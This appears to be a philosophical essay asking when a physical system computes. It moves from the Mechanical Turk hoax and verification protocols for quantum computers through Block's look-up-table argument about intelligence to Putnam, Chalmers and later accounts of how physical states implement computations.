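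This treats the key as an input and the moves as an output, and shows that the moves don't depend on the key in the way a spring would require. It proves only that the spring wasn't driving the moves. Willis also noted that the exhibitor displayed the machinery freely at rest but never in motion, and always opened the doors in the same order, which would be odd if there was nothing to hide. Behind the drawer was a space 14 inches deep, 8 inches high and nearly 4 feet long that the audience never saw, and Willis drew the positions in which a player of ordinary size could avoid being seen.

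Willis began with a bad argument, that the movements of a mechanism are "necessarily limited and uniform", so no mechanism could respond to the changing circumstances of a game. The American writer Edgar Allan Poe, who saw the Turk in Richmond, made a similar argument in an 1836 essay. He wrote that each step in a calculation by Babbage's engine follows inevitably from the last, whereas no move in chess follows inevitably from another. But the opponent's move is just an input, like the setting of the adder box's dials. Neither is determined in advance, and the machine needs only a rule for responding to it. Poe added that a true machine would win every game, since anyone who could make it win one could use the same principle to make it win them all. Decades of mediocre chess programs have disproved this, though better ones now beat the best human players.

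Pollin (1997), in *April 1836 (Notes)*, finds most of Poe's essay second-hand, but reports that a later historian of the Turk credited Poe with two original observations. The first is that the Turk's moves came at irregular intervals. This is weak evidence for a person, because a program that searches for good moves may also take longer over some positions. The second is that the Turk shook its head and rolled its eyes only when the next move was obvious. A designer who wanted the figure to look thoughtful would have done the opposite. Poe thought that a person busy with a difficult position had no attention to spare for the head and eyes, as one would expect of a single operator with several jobs.

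The most telling evidence concerned Maelzel's assistant, William Schlumberger. Poe noticed that nobody ever saw him while the Turk was playing, though he was often around just before and after, and that the exhibitions in Richmond stopped when he fell ill. Losing an essential mechanic might also have stopped the show, but a mechanic would not have needed to disappear during the games. Poe was right that Schlumberger was inside. Pollin records that two boys in Baltimore had already seen him climb out of the machine in 1827, and that a local paper printed their story. Evans quotes a professor, George Allen, who said that a noise "between a rattle, a cough, and a sneeze" once came from inside the Turk, and that the Turk sometimes lost because Schlumberger had drunk too much wine.

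Neither Willis nor Poe worked out how the player followed the game. Willis thought that he looked out through the Turk's waistcoat and put his own arm into its sleeve. Poe complained, reasonably, that Willis had shown only how the trick might work, when countless other arrangements would work as well. Poe then made the same mistake, also putting the player's head in the Turk's chest, and explained the six candles on the board as light for someone peering out through gauze. Pollin's explanation is that they masked the smell of the candle burning inside. In *E. A. Poe and the Turk*, the chess writer batgirl concludes that Poe got most of it right except the central secret of how the figure was controlled.

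### Checking a quantum computer

The Turk's audience had to wait for the hidden player to cough or fall ill. A better test would set a task that an impostor is bound to fail, and cryptographers have had such tests for quantum computers since 2018. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these machines work on qubits, whose states are not always clearly distinguishable the way 0 and 1 are. Some of their answers are easy to check, since anyone can multiply 89 and 97 to confirm that they are the factors of 8,633. But if a box predicts how a complicated molecule will behave, an ordinary computer may be unable to confirm the answer in a reasonable time.

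In 2018, Zvika Brakerski, Urmila Mahadev and colleagues described a test for whether a device is quantum. The tester needs only an ordinary computer.

1. The tester sends the device a scrambling rule under which each output comes from exactly two inputs. Anyone can apply the rule, but finding two inputs with the same output takes a secret key, which the tester keeps.
2. The device applies the rule to a superposition, a quantum combination of all the inputs at once, and reports one output. This leaves it with a combination of the two inputs that produce that output.
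3. The tester tosses a coin and sets one of two tasks. One is to report either of the two inputs. The other is to pick some digit positions and report whether the inputs differ in an even or an odd number of them.
4. The tester uses the key to find both inputs and checks the report.

If the inputs are 0110 and 1011, for example, they differ in the first, second and fourth positions, so a device that picks the first and fourth should report "even". A guess would be right half the time, so the tester repeats the test many times.

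A quantum device can do either task, depending on how it measures its qubits, but it can't do both, because measuring destroys the combination. An ordinary program doesn't have this limitation, so if it could do each task reliably, we could copy it after the second step, give each copy a different task, and get both one of the inputs and a fact about how it differs from the other. Brakerski and colleagues proved that no efficient method can obtain both, provided that a certain mathematical problem is hard.

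In the same year, Mahadev extended the approach to check the answer to any quantum computation. Earlier work had shown how to turn a computation into a set of qubits whose energy is low only if the claimed answer is right. Someone with quantum equipment could check the energy by measuring a few qubits, each in one of two ways. Mahadev's tester has no such equipment and must leave the measuring to the untrusted device. The device must therefore first commit to its qubits by reporting scrambled outputs that depend on them. In some rounds the tester checks this commitment, and in others the tester uses the key to decode the measurements. The scrambling rules don't reveal which of the two measurements the tester wants for each qubit, so the device can't produce false results to match. Each repetition makes a wrong answer less likely to pass.

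Both protocols assume that even a quantum computer can't quickly solve a problem called learning with errors, which is to find secret whole numbers from equations that are slightly wrong. Suppose the secret numbers are 4 and 7, and we keep only the remainder after dividing by 17. Then 3 × 4 + 5 × 7 is 47, which leaves 13, and 6 × 4 + 2 × 7 is 38, which leaves 4. Someone who receives 12 and 5, each wrong by one, and solves the equations in the usual way gets 5 and 13 instead of 4 and 7. With a few more equations, they could easily try all 289 pairs and see which fits best. The protocols assume that no fast method exists when there are hundreds of unknowns.

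Nobody has proved that quantum computers can't solve learning with errors quickly. In April 2024 Yilei Chen announced a fast quantum method for a wide range of cases, but about a week later two readers, including Thomas Vidick, a co-author of the 2018 test, independently found an error that Chen could not repair. That August NIST published an encryption standard that relies on a close relative of the problem, and in March 2025 it chose a back-up based on different mathematics in case someone finds a weakness. A fast quantum method for learning with errors would also remove the guarantee behind Mahadev's protocol.

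In 2013 Ben Reichardt, Falk Unger and Umesh Vazirani showed that a tester can avoid the cryptography by checking two quantum devices against each other, if the devices share linked qubits and can't communicate. The tester then has to assume that the devices are isolated, instead of making an assumption about mathematics. In 2023 Daiwei Zhu and colleagues reported running small interactive tests on a quantum computer made of trapped ions. The experiment showed that the exchange works on real hardware, but it could not have exposed an ordinary computer programmed to fake the results, because such a computer could have solved problems of that size.

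If the assumption holds, a full-size test would rule out a box containing only a clerk with pencil and paper, but not one whose clerk also had a quantum computer. The test would not reveal whether the device used ions, superconducting circuits or light.

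## Does it matter how the box gets from input to output?

No test from outside can fully settle what a box contains. That matters if only some contents would make the box a computing device, and the planets give a reason to think so. Jupiter is about 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. By a rule that Johannes Kepler published in 1619, its year lasts as many Earth years as the square root of 5.2 × 5.2 × 5.2, which is just under 11.9. Jupiter completes its orbit in that time without doing the calculation an astronomer needs to work it out.

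### Satisfying a function and computing it

The philosopher Robert Cummins, whose 1989 account Shagrir examines, says that a physical system *satisfies* a function if some causal process in it turns each input into the function's output for that input. Planets satisfy functions because a planet's position and speed today determine where it will be tomorrow. Stomachs and washing machines satisfy functions too. To *compute* a function is to satisfy it in a particular way. Cummins's example of satisfying a function without computing it is a set mousetrap, which snaps when tripped.

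These are physical functions. The adder box turns dial positions into lamp settings, and it adds because the positions and settings represent numbers. Churchland and her colleagues' definition requires roughly this and no more, so it has trouble excluding sieves.

According to Piccinini (2007), in *Computing Mechanisms*, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn add a very strict requirement: a system computes only if representations of rules inside it cause the steps it takes. This excludes Jupiter, since no copy of Kepler's rule steers it, and Piccinini cites Fodor among the philosophers who treat planets as clear cases of things that don't compute. But the requirement oddly treats the two adder boxes differently. The clerk's box passes because the clerk reads and follows a page of rules, while the other box fails because it contains only gates. Most Turing machines fail too. The one that prints 010101,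 for example, has no description of its own rules on its tape. Piccinini reasonably objects that a definition of computing should not exclude Turing machines.

Cummins's own condition is weaker. Computing is executing a program, and a system executes a program if it goes through the steps the program describes, each one leading to the next. No part of the system has to read the program or direct the work.

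The box of gates meets this condition. With the dials at 3 and 1, for example, one gate produces a carry, and later gates combine it with the 2-wires to light the left-hand lamp. Each gate on its own only satisfies a function, but the wiring feeds one gate's output into another in the order that column addition requires. The order also matters physically because, as Piccinini points out about a larger adder, a carry that arrives too late can't affect the result.

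The clerk's four rules are steps too. Whether the person in the fourth box goes through steps may depend on their habits. Someone who counts "three, four" has gone through steps, but someone who remembers that three and one make four may not have, or at least not any they could report.

### How many steps does it take?

Computer scientists usually keep the phrase "executes a program" for machines, such as laptops, that can do different jobs by storing different programs. Piccinini argues that, in this strict sense, the box of gates executes no program, so on Cummins's account it wouldn't compute. In Cummins's looser sense, he adds, everything that computes executes a program, so the account can't explain why a laptop is so much more versatile than an adder.

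A clerk does differ from the gates, since a clerk with a new page of rules could subtract, whereas someone would have to rewire the gates to make them subtract. But this is mainly an objection to Cummins's choice of words. He could say that computing is following steps and keep "program" for machines that can switch from one set of steps to another.

A bigger problem is that a process can have steps without being a computation. Shagrir gives the example of baking a pie. He also describes Itamar Pitowsky's device for averaging three numbers, an insulated container with two removable barriers that divide it into three equal sections. Suppose the sections start at 10, 20 and 60 degrees. If someone removes both barriers at once, the temperature settles at 30, the average. If they remove only the first barrier, the first two sections settle at 15, and removing the second barrier then brings the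 whole container to 30.

If computing requires at least two steps, the container computes only when someone removes the barriers one at a time, which is hard to believe. If one step is enough, boiling water and the mousetrap both compute. Shagrir concludes that steps may help distinguish one kind of computing from another, but not computing from everything else.

He seems to be right about steps, but that doesn't show that what happens inside the box never matters. The two ways of using the container are nearly the same process, whereas a look-up table and a set of adding gates have much less in common.

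### Every conversation in advance

Piccinini calls look-up tables borderline cases of computing, and Shagrir, in *Why we view the brain as a computer* (2006), calls them fuzzy cases. The best-known look-up table in philosophy comes from an argument about intelligence in Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981).

The argument concerns a test that Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Judges are easy to fool. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and returning stock questions, and his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block therefore drops the judge and considers a stronger standard, which defines intelligence entirely by input-output behaviour. Under this standard, a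 system is intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone might type, including remarks that nobody ever makes.

Block then describes a machine that meets the standard for an hour:

1. Since a keyboard has finitely many keys and people type at a limited speed, there are only finitely many conversations that fit into an hour. A team of programmers lists them all.
2. The programmers keep the conversations in which the second speaker makes sense. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
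3. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the person replies, the machine finds a conversation that begins with those three lines and prints the fourth, and so on.

In a later version, a request to explain general relativity gets the answer "Ask my nephew, he's the professor." The machine handles everything this well, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it.

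Block compares the machine to a man who plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. His play seems brilliant until we learn how he does it. The machine is less like the Turk, because Schlumberger had to follow the game from inside the chest, while Block's programmers never see the questions and need not be alive when they are asked.

Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. He claims only that at least one way of producing sensible replies is unintelligent, and he thinks this method is an example. He allows that Martians whose minds worked quite differently from ours might be as intelligent as we are.

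### How the table grows

Block's machine has to store an entry for every possible history, not just every possible remark. The clerk who left a pebble on the desk is a small example of how many entries this can require. After the first sum with two odd numbers, this clerk's answers were often 2 too high. A table that reproduced the clerk's answers, including the wrong ones, from the dial settings alone would need an entry for every possible sequence of settings so far, and each sum has sixteen possible settings.

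| Which sum | Entries needed for its answer |
|---|---|
| 1st | 16 |
| 2nd | 256 |
| 5th | 1,048,576 |
| 10th | about 1.1 trillion |

The clerk needs only a pebble to keep track of the state. Two tables of sixteen entries would also be enough, one for a clear desk and one for a desk with a pebble on it, as long as something kept track of which to use. A single state can represent a vast number of histories when the differences between them no longer matter.

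Conversations grow much faster. Block starts from an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words, and guesses that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation has a hundred such sentences, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, limits the judge to 500 characters a turn, mostly in common words, and still gets about 10³⁶⁷ possible messages. Over fifty turns that makes more than 10¹⁸⁰⁰⁰ conversations. (McDermott's own total is 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰, which is too low for those figures.)

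### Can an impossible machine prove anything?

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepts that a machine that passes the test with memorised replies is conceivable, so passing doesn't logically guarantee intelligence. He proposes adding the condition that the system must not need storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, which rules out memorised replies. This condition concerns the inside of the machine, but Shieber argues that a test from outside can establish it, because a machine that memorised its replies would soon need more storage than the universe could hold.

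Shieber's *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014) tightens the limit by including the time it takes to fetch an answer. Doubling the length of a conversation squares the number of possible conversations, but a store with twice the radius has only eight times as much room, and signals from its far side take twice as long to arrive. A later blog post about the paper, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), says that a memorising machine could pass only a test lasting at most a few seconds.

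Block anticipated the point about size. He was arguing against a claim about what intelligence is, and he says that a merely possible counterexample is enough to refute such a claim, even one that the laws of physics forbid. He also suggests, less persuasively, that matter might be infinitely divisible somewhere, so the tapes could fit inside a human head.

Shieber and Block can both be right because they ask different questions. If a real machine talks sensibly for an hour, physical limits give us an excellent reason to believe that it isn't reading from a complete table. But we can't infer from those limits whether such a table would be intelligent if it could exist.

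Another reply is that the table might be intelligent after all. McDermott suggests that an automatic procedure could make the table, instead of writers imagining conversations. If cognitive scientists had a working computer model of a mind, the procedure could convert it into a table, much as programmers speed up software by calculating some results in advance. The table would then be an optimised version of the model, and he sees no reason to grant mental states to only one of them. But Block could answer that any thinking took place while the procedure was running, and that the table only stores the results.

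*Behaviorism and psychologism* agrees that Block's machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. That behaviour certainly has gaps, since the machine has no information about anything that happened after the programmers finished and can't respond once its hour is up. Block replies that a castaway can be intelligent without knowing the news, and that people have a time limit too, since they die. These are fair answers, but a person who happens to stop still differs from a table that has run out of entries.

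### Does the table compute?

None of this settles whether a look-up table is a computing device. The physical objection doesn't apply to the look-up table in the adder box, which has only sixteen entries.

Block's argument gives no reason to deny that his machine computes. The machine compares what someone typed with the stored conversations, skips those that differ and prints the right line from one that matches, which is an algorithm. In the same paper, Block imagines a computer that predicts what someone will type by working out the paths of all the particles in that person's body. He doubts that this computer would be intelligent, because it is only computing paths. So he assumes that something can compute a great deal without being intelligent.

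The smaller table can also need a surprising amount of machinery. In an electronic version, the slot for 3 and 2 should open only if three particular wires from the dials are on and the fourth is off. Checking this takes a gate with four inputs, and each of the sixteen slots needs one. The box that looks up its answers could easily contain more gates than the one that adds.

It seems best to say that the look-up box computes the same function as the box of gates, but by an algorithm that doesn't involve adding. Retrieving a stored answer is itself a simple procedure. People do contrast looking something up with working it out, and the Mathematical Tables Project computed logarithms so that others could look them up. But this contrast is between two ways of getting a logarithm.

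This is less clear for the simplest tables. Suppose the dials directly turned a drum painted with sixteen lamp patterns, so that the right one appeared in a window. That single movement would not be obviously different in kind from a mousetrap snapping. But a logic gate, whose whole behaviour fits in a table with four rows, is no more complicated than the drum.

### A gate worked by a cat

In *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, Block describes an AND gate, whose output is 1 only if both its inputs are 1. An electrical version has two switches, one after the other in a circuit, so current reaches an electromagnet only when both are closed. The electromagnet then pulls a third switch shut.

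The other version uses three mice and a cat on a leash. Two of the mice are in cages, and feeding one means letting it into a part of its cage where the cat can see it. Seeing one mouse isn't enough to make the cat pull hard, but when it sees both, it strains at the leash until it lifts a door, which lets the third mouse reach some cheese.

| First mouse | Second mouse | Third mouse |
|---|---|---|
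| hungry | hungry | hungry |
| fed | hungry | hungry |
| hungry | fed | hungry |
| fed | fed | fed |

If "fed" stands for 1 and "hungry" for 0, this is an AND gate. It is computationally equivalent to the electrical one, although they share only this pattern. The pattern depends on the labels. If "hungry" stands for 1 and "fed" for 0, the same cat and mice make an OR gate, which outputs 1 if at least one input is 1.

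Block uses the two gates to show where computational explanations end. Suppose a machine multiplies 6 by 3 by starting at 0 and adding 6 three times, while a counter goes down from 3 to 0. This explains multiplication in terms of adding, subtracting one, and checking for zero, which are simpler operations. We can explain the adding, in turn, in terms of gates. But to explain how a gate works, we have to describe magnets or cats, so gates count as primitive components.

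Block thinks the method matters for larger devices. One multiplier might work in decimal throughout, while another converts its inputs to binary, multiplies, and converts the result back. He doesn't count them as computationally equivalent, even though they always give the same answers. For gates, giving the same answers is enough to be equivalent. "Primitive processors are the only computational devices for which behaviorism is true," he writes, and by behaviourism he means classifying things by their actual and potential behaviour alone.

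### Where the looking stops

An account based on what happens inside the box therefore still relies on input-output behaviour, but that of the box's components. This might seem to refute the account, because if behaviour is enough to classify a gate, it could presumably be enough to classify the whole box, which may be one component of a scoreboard.

But we can explain how the box of gates adds by describing the carries and the order in which the gates combine them, and the look-up box has a different explanation. The cat's gate has no such explanation. A demand for the right kind of inside can therefore stop at the gates without being arbitrary, because computational explanations end there.

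Piccinini also treats logic gates as primitive, though he notes that some old mechanical calculators were built instead from simple parts that handled several digits at once. Block concedes that the boundary is fuzzy. According to SelfAwarePatterns' *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), Block accepts in a newer paper that people can argue about whether a particular level is computational, but maintains that anyone who keeps going down will eventually reach something that isn't.

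So we can still require looking inside the box, even though we judge its primitive components only by their behaviour. But that requirement can cover only how the components fit together, not what they contain.

It also leaves open whether a gate on its own computes. Block calls it a computational device, and Piccinini says it performs a computation, though a trivial one. For Cummins it only satisfies a function, as a mousetrap does. Cummins's view has some merit, since a cat pulling at its leash is not obviously doing anything that a mousetrap isn't. The gate is useful because its output is of the same kind as its inputs, so the third mouse, once fed, can serve as the first mouse of another gate. With enough cats and a few other gate designs, someone could build the whole adder box this way. A mousetrap could in principle be part of a computing device too, if its snap served as the input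 to something else, so whether a component computes may depend on the system around it.

Block adds that someone could build an adder in which every gate was a complete computer, or a person, though this would be wasteful. If the gates were computers, the real primitive components would be the ordinary gates inside them. Similarly, in the clerk's box, the clerk follows the first rule by checking whether two marks differ, as the first gate does with its two wires. If seeing a difference involves computation in the brain, as many scientists believe, then the lowest primitives are somewhere in the clerk's head. But the page of rules doesn't depend on how the clerk tells a cross from a circle, which is a question for people who study vision, just as the pull on the leash is a question for people who study cats.

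## When do physical states match the states of a computation?

The wires in the box of gates carry voltages, and an electrician could describe everything they do without mentioning digits or carries. To say that the box adds by columns, we need a mapping between its physical states and the states of the abstract procedure. The most permissive view accepts any mapping under which the changes in physical state match the steps of the procedure. By that standard a rock computes too, and much of the later work is an attempt to explain what is wrong with the rock's mapping.

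### The simple mapping account

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam proposed this view in the 1960s, and Peter Godfrey-Smith later named it the simple mapping account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two conditions for a physical system to perform a computation:

1. Some mapping pairs the system's physical states with the states of the computation.
2. For every step of the computation from one state to another, if the system is in a physical state paired with the first, it then goes into a physical state paired with the second.

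A mapping can match many physical states to one computational state. The voltage on a wire can take infinitely many values, while a binary digit has only two. An engineer might therefore count anything below 1 volt as 0 and anything above 4 volts as 1, and ignore the range between.

The "if" in the second condition is weak because it concerns only what the system actually does. A system can meet the condition even if a state occurs only once and the right state just happens to follow.

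The encyclopedia's example is a rock warming in the morning sun. The computation to match is that of a device with two states, 0 and 1, that switches at every step. A NOT gate, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, does this if its output becomes its next input. Starting from 0, the device goes through the states 0, 1, 0, 1. Suppose the rock warms by one degree an hour.

| Time | Temperature of the rock | Paired state |
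|---|---|---|
| 7:00 | 15 degrees | 0 |
| 8:00 | 16 degrees | 1 |
| 9:00 | 17 degrees | 0 |
| 10:00 | 18 degrees | 1 |

Each rock state paired with 0 is followed by one paired with 1, and vice versa. Both conditions hold, so the rock has computed 0101. We could also pair the four temperatures with the four settings of Turing's machine for printing 010101. The rock would then have gone through those settings in order, though it printed nothing.

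### Putnam's argument

In 1988 Putnam argued that something similar is true of every ordinary object. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the argument in detail before criticising it. The argument concerns finite-state automata without inputs, which are abstract machines with finitely many states and a fixed rule for which state comes next.

1. An ordinary object is open to its surroundings. Radiation and gravity from some natural clock always affect it, so its total physical state, described in perfect detail, is never the same at two different times.
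2. Choose any period, say from 12:00 to 12:07, and divide it into seven minutes. Group together all the total states the rock passes through in the first minute and call the group s1. Do the same for the other minutes, up to s7. Since no total state occurs twice, the groups don't overlap.
3. Choose any automaton without inputs. Putnam's example alternates between two states, A and B, so in seven steps it goes through ABABABA.
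4. Define a physical state *a* as being in s1, s3, s5 or s7, and another, *b*, as being in s2, s4 or s6.
5. Pair *a* with A and *b* with B. During those seven minutes the rock goes through *abababa*, as the automaton requires.

Putnam added that *a* causes *b*, because the laws of nature determine what the rock does next, given its total state and everything acting on it from outside.

Ian Hinckfuss had earlier wondered whether the countless processes in a pail of water might, by chance, briefly run a human being's program. Putnam's argument doesn't depend on chance. John Searle similarly claimed that his wall was running a word processor. If Putnam's argument is right, calling a laptop a computing device doesn't distinguish it from a pail of water.

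A natural objection is that "s1, s3, s5 or s7" is a jumble of states, not a real physical state. Godfrey-Smith suggests requiring the physical states in a group to resemble one another, as all voltages above 4 volts do. Chalmers doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural groups, and looks elsewhere for the mistake.

### What is left when the inputs and outputs are fixed

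Putnam accepted that we can't pair inputs and outputs with physical events as freely as we pair the states in between. A rock has nothing that shows 5 when someone enters 3 and 2, so he did not conclude that rocks add. This leaves the weaker claim that any system with a given input-output behaviour implements all of the infinitely many automata that have that behaviour.

Chalmers illustrates this with two automata. One outputs 0 whatever number it receives. The other tests whether the number is prime, then outputs 0 either way. If Putnam is right, anything that implements the first also implements the second.

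The same would be true of the adder boxes, so the look-up table would be carrying digits just as much as the gates are. We would normally open a box to find out which method it uses. If Putnam is right, that wouldn't help, because we could pair whatever we found inside with the states of any method that gives the same sums. Godfrey-Smith, in *Online Papers*, describes the threat to theories of the mind as a dilemma in which a functional description either applies trivially to any complex system or only describes behaviour.

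### Labels chosen in advance

Jack Copeland replied in 1996 that such mappings are made in the wrong order. *Do Walls Compute After All?* (Scheutz, 1998) explains how someone would have to describe a wall as running a word processor. They would first record what a real computer did while it ran the program, and then match the entries in the record to successive states of the wall, so the computer would have done all the computing.

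Copeland therefore sets two conditions on the mapping. We must not construct it after the fact, and it must correctly describe what the system would have done in other circumstances. He thinks either condition alone rules out the alleged problem cases.

The box of gates meets the first condition because an engineer can write down the voltage ranges and the lamp code before anyone touches the dials. The box then gives sums that the engineer never worked out. Putnam's rock fails it because nobody can list at 11:59 the total states the rock will be in over the next minute.

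But the warming rock can meet the first condition. Someone could announce at dawn that odd temperatures will count as 0 and even ones as 1, and if the weather forecast is good enough, the rock will go through 0101 as it warms. So the first condition isn't enough for a pattern this simple.

Scheutz found a more general way around it. The labeller announces in advance that whatever state the wall is in during the first interval will count as the automaton's first state, whatever state it is in during the second will count as the automaton's next state, and so on. Whatever happens at the wall's surface will count as the input. The labels are therefore assigned beforehand, even though nobody has identified the states they refer to.

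However, this labeller has to run the automaton to find out what any state of the wall stands for, and so learns nothing from the wall, like the interpreter of the desert box that always shows a star. The main question seems to be whether the wall or the labeller does the computing, and the timing of the labels is only a rough guide to the answer. Scheutz concludes only that we need a better theory of implementation, not that walls compute in any interesting sense.

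### What would have happened otherwise

Copeland's second condition, which is also central to Chalmers's criticism of Putnam, replaces the weak "if" with a stronger one. If the system *were* in a physical state paired with the first state of a computational step, however it got there, it *would* go into a physical state paired with the second.

The warming rock fails this test. On an overcast morning, a rock at 15 degrees at 7:00 might still be at 15 degrees at 8:00, so 0 would follow 0. Putnam's rock fails for a similar reason. His argument that *a* leads to *b* relies on knowing everything that acts on the rock during the next minute. If a dog had knocked the rock over at 12:01, it might have entered a total state that belongs to none of his groups.

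Chalmers adds that an automaton may have states it doesn't enter on a particular run. For example, it might go from C to D if it started at C. Putnam's mapping doesn't pair C or D with any physical state, so it matches only one run of the automaton and not the automaton itself.

The box of gates passes the test. With the dials at 3 and 2 there is no carry, but turning the second dial to 3 would have produced one, and the lamps would have shown 6.

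No device works correctly in all circumstances. Scheutz points out that a PC fails in a strong magnetic field. Chalmers makes an exception for extraordinary surroundings, which seems fair, but the exception doesn't cover clouds, because they are ordinary.

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, objects that steps that never happen can't affect what is happening now. His example, from Turing, is a wheel that clicks round through three positions, one each second, unless someone applies a brake. The brake gives the wheel more than one possible future. But if we know that nobody will apply the brake for the next few seconds, the wheel goes through 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, and any counter can match that sequence if we pair counts 1 and 4 with the first position, 2 and 5 with the second, and 3 and 6 with the third.

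Bishop argues against the idea that running a program could produce experience. He imagines deleting the unused parts of a robot's program one at a time while the robot looks at a red square, and finds it implausible that the deletions could change what it experiences.

That may be right about experience, but not about computing. Suppose we set the dials of the gate box to 3 and 2, then cut away every part that makes no difference to this sum, until the lamps are wired to show 5. The lamps look the same as before, but the box would now also show 5 for 0 and 0, so it isn't adding. Whether a box computes a function therefore depends partly on what it would do with inputs it isn't being given.

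### A clock, a dial and a list

Chalmers then shows that the stronger "if" is still not enough. Suppose the rock contains a clock, meaning any part that reliably goes through a sequence of states whatever the conditions, and a dial, meaning any part that stays as someone has set it, such as a mark on the surface. The rock then implements every automaton that takes no inputs. One example is an automaton that alternates between states A and B, or between C and D if it starts from C.

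| | Tick 1 | Tick 2 | Tick 3 | Tick 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | A | B | A | B |
| Dial at 2 | C | D | C | D |

Even if the dial is actually at 1, a rock in a state paired with C would next go into a state paired with D, because the clock would advance and the dial would stay at its setting. Chalmers concludes that automata without inputs are too trivial to matter, since each one follows a fixed path that ends in a loop.

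A clock alone can't match the branching paths that inputs create, but a list of everything that has happened so far can. Suppose the device that always outputs 0 also lists each number it receives and each tick since then. We can pair the list "7, then two ticks" with the state in which the prime-testing automaton is trying to divide 7 by 3, and every other possible list with the state the automaton would be in after the same history. All the conditionals are then true, including those about numbers nobody enters. So the device that always outputs 0 also tests for primes, provided it has a list and a dial. Chalmers calls this result "quite counterintuitive". Likewise, we could make the look-up box carry digits by attaching a roll of paper that recorded the dial settings and the time.

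### A separate part for each part of the state

Chalmers's remedy is to look at states that have parts. The state of a Turing machine includes a symbol in each square of its tape, and the rules say how each part depends on others. He calls an automaton of this kind a combinatorial state automaton. A physical system implements one only if it meets two requirements:

- Each part of the abstract state corresponds to a separate region of the system.
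- The states of these regions cause the next ones in the way the rules require. This must hold for every combination of states and inputs, including those that never come up.

In the box of gates, the carry has its own wire. With the dials at 0 and 2, the lamps normally show 2. If an engineer powers the carry wire by hand, the later gates combine its signal with that of the 2-wire, which is already on, and the lamps show 4, as column addition requires when there is a carry.

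The look-up box has no such part, even with the roll of paper attached. It still gives the right sums, but there is no carry to interfere with, so it doesn't implement column addition. Putnam's argument had removed the difference between the two boxes, and Chalmers's condition restores it.

The warming rock still fails because of the weather. A rock with a clock still counts as a device that alternates between 0 and 1, because that device's state has only one part. But no ordinary rock would count as a machine with a thousand interacting parts.

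Chalmers mentions two problems with his own account. The first is that it still allows some false implementations, at least in theory. If every region of a system recorded every region's previous contents, we could again choose the labels to suit any automaton. With three regions, the records would triple in length at every step. After a hundred steps they would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times their original length, and the system would be larger than the known universe. Like Block's table of conversations, such a system could not be built in practice, but it is still a counterexample to a definition. Chalmers thinks the system lacks the right causal structure and leaves it to others to say exactly what is missing.

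The condition may also exclude too much. A computer with virtual memory moves stored items to wherever there is space, so an item may not have a region of its own.

Schweizer (2019), in *Computation in Physical Systems: a Normative Mapping Account*, argues that causal conditions also exclude the original kind of computing, a person computing by hand. He runs a small Turing machine this way, drawing the tape after every step. The machine adds a 1 to a row of 1s, turning 01100 into 01110. The drawings are a computation, but none of them causes the next. Schweizer produces each one by understanding the rules and choosing to follow them, and nobody knows how to describe this process as physical regularities that mirror the machine's table. He therefore keeps the simple mapping account and treats computing as a matter of convention. On his view a stone can count as computing, but there is usually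 little point in describing it that way.

Schweizer is right that a drawing doesn't produce the next drawing by itself, but a wire in the gate box doesn't light a lamp by itself either. If the last drawing had contained a different symbol, Schweizer would have drawn something different next. Chalmers requires this kind of dependence, and it can take any route through a brain, however indirect. The example does show that the system has to include the person as well as the paper.

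### Neither more nor less

The most recent of these repairs is the robust mapping account, from a 2024 book by Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini. Its central condition, as they explain in *Introductory Remarks on The Physical Signature of Computation*, is that a physical state must provide "neither more nor less" information about the course of the computation than the abstract state we pair it with. Kersten's (2026) review of the book, *Neal Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini, The Physical Signature of Computation*, describes the other requirements. The system needs physical states for the values of the computation's variables, and its lawful physical changes must correspond to the computation's steps.

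The warming rock's temperature gives us too much information. If we know only that the alternating device is in state 0, we know that 1 comes next, but not how many steps it has taken. If we know that the rock is at 17 degrees, we also know that this is the second 0.

The box of gates matches the states of the computation better. Readings of 4.2 and 4.8 volts on the carry wire both mean that there is a carry, and we can't learn anything more about the sum from either. A faulty wire at 2.5 volts might settle either way, so we couldn't tell from that reading whether there is a carry.

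This condition also identifies a feature that the clock, the list and the ever-growing records share: they never lose information about their past. A clock's state shows how long it has been running, and a list shows every input so far. To pair such an object with an automaton, the labeller has to group together histories that leave the object in different states. In the gates, different histories can physically lead to the same state, as when the carry wire ends up in the same condition after 1 and 3 as after 3 and 1. Kersten reports that the book rejects a construction like Chalmers's on these grounds. This diagnosis seems better than the earlier ones because it explains why the labeller ends up doing the work of the computation.

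The condition may be too strict, however. Fifty pebbles on the literal-minded clerk's desk have the same effect as one, but they also show that there have been at least fifty sums with two odd numbers, which we couldn't learn from the abstract state "there is a carry". Read strictly, the condition implies that the desk doesn't implement the two-state machine, although it behaves exactly like one.

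Real circuits also contain traces of their history, since a chip that has been working hard is warmer. Anderson and Piccinini can reply that only certain parts of the system are relevant, and that a chip's relevant states are its voltages, not its temperature. This reply doesn't work for the desk, where the pebbles are the relevant part. There they would probably have to say that the clerk implements a different machine, one that counts.

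### Does everything compute something?

Each rock might perform some computations even if no rock performs all of them. Chalmers accepts that every system implements an automaton with one state, and that most systems implement an automaton with two states.

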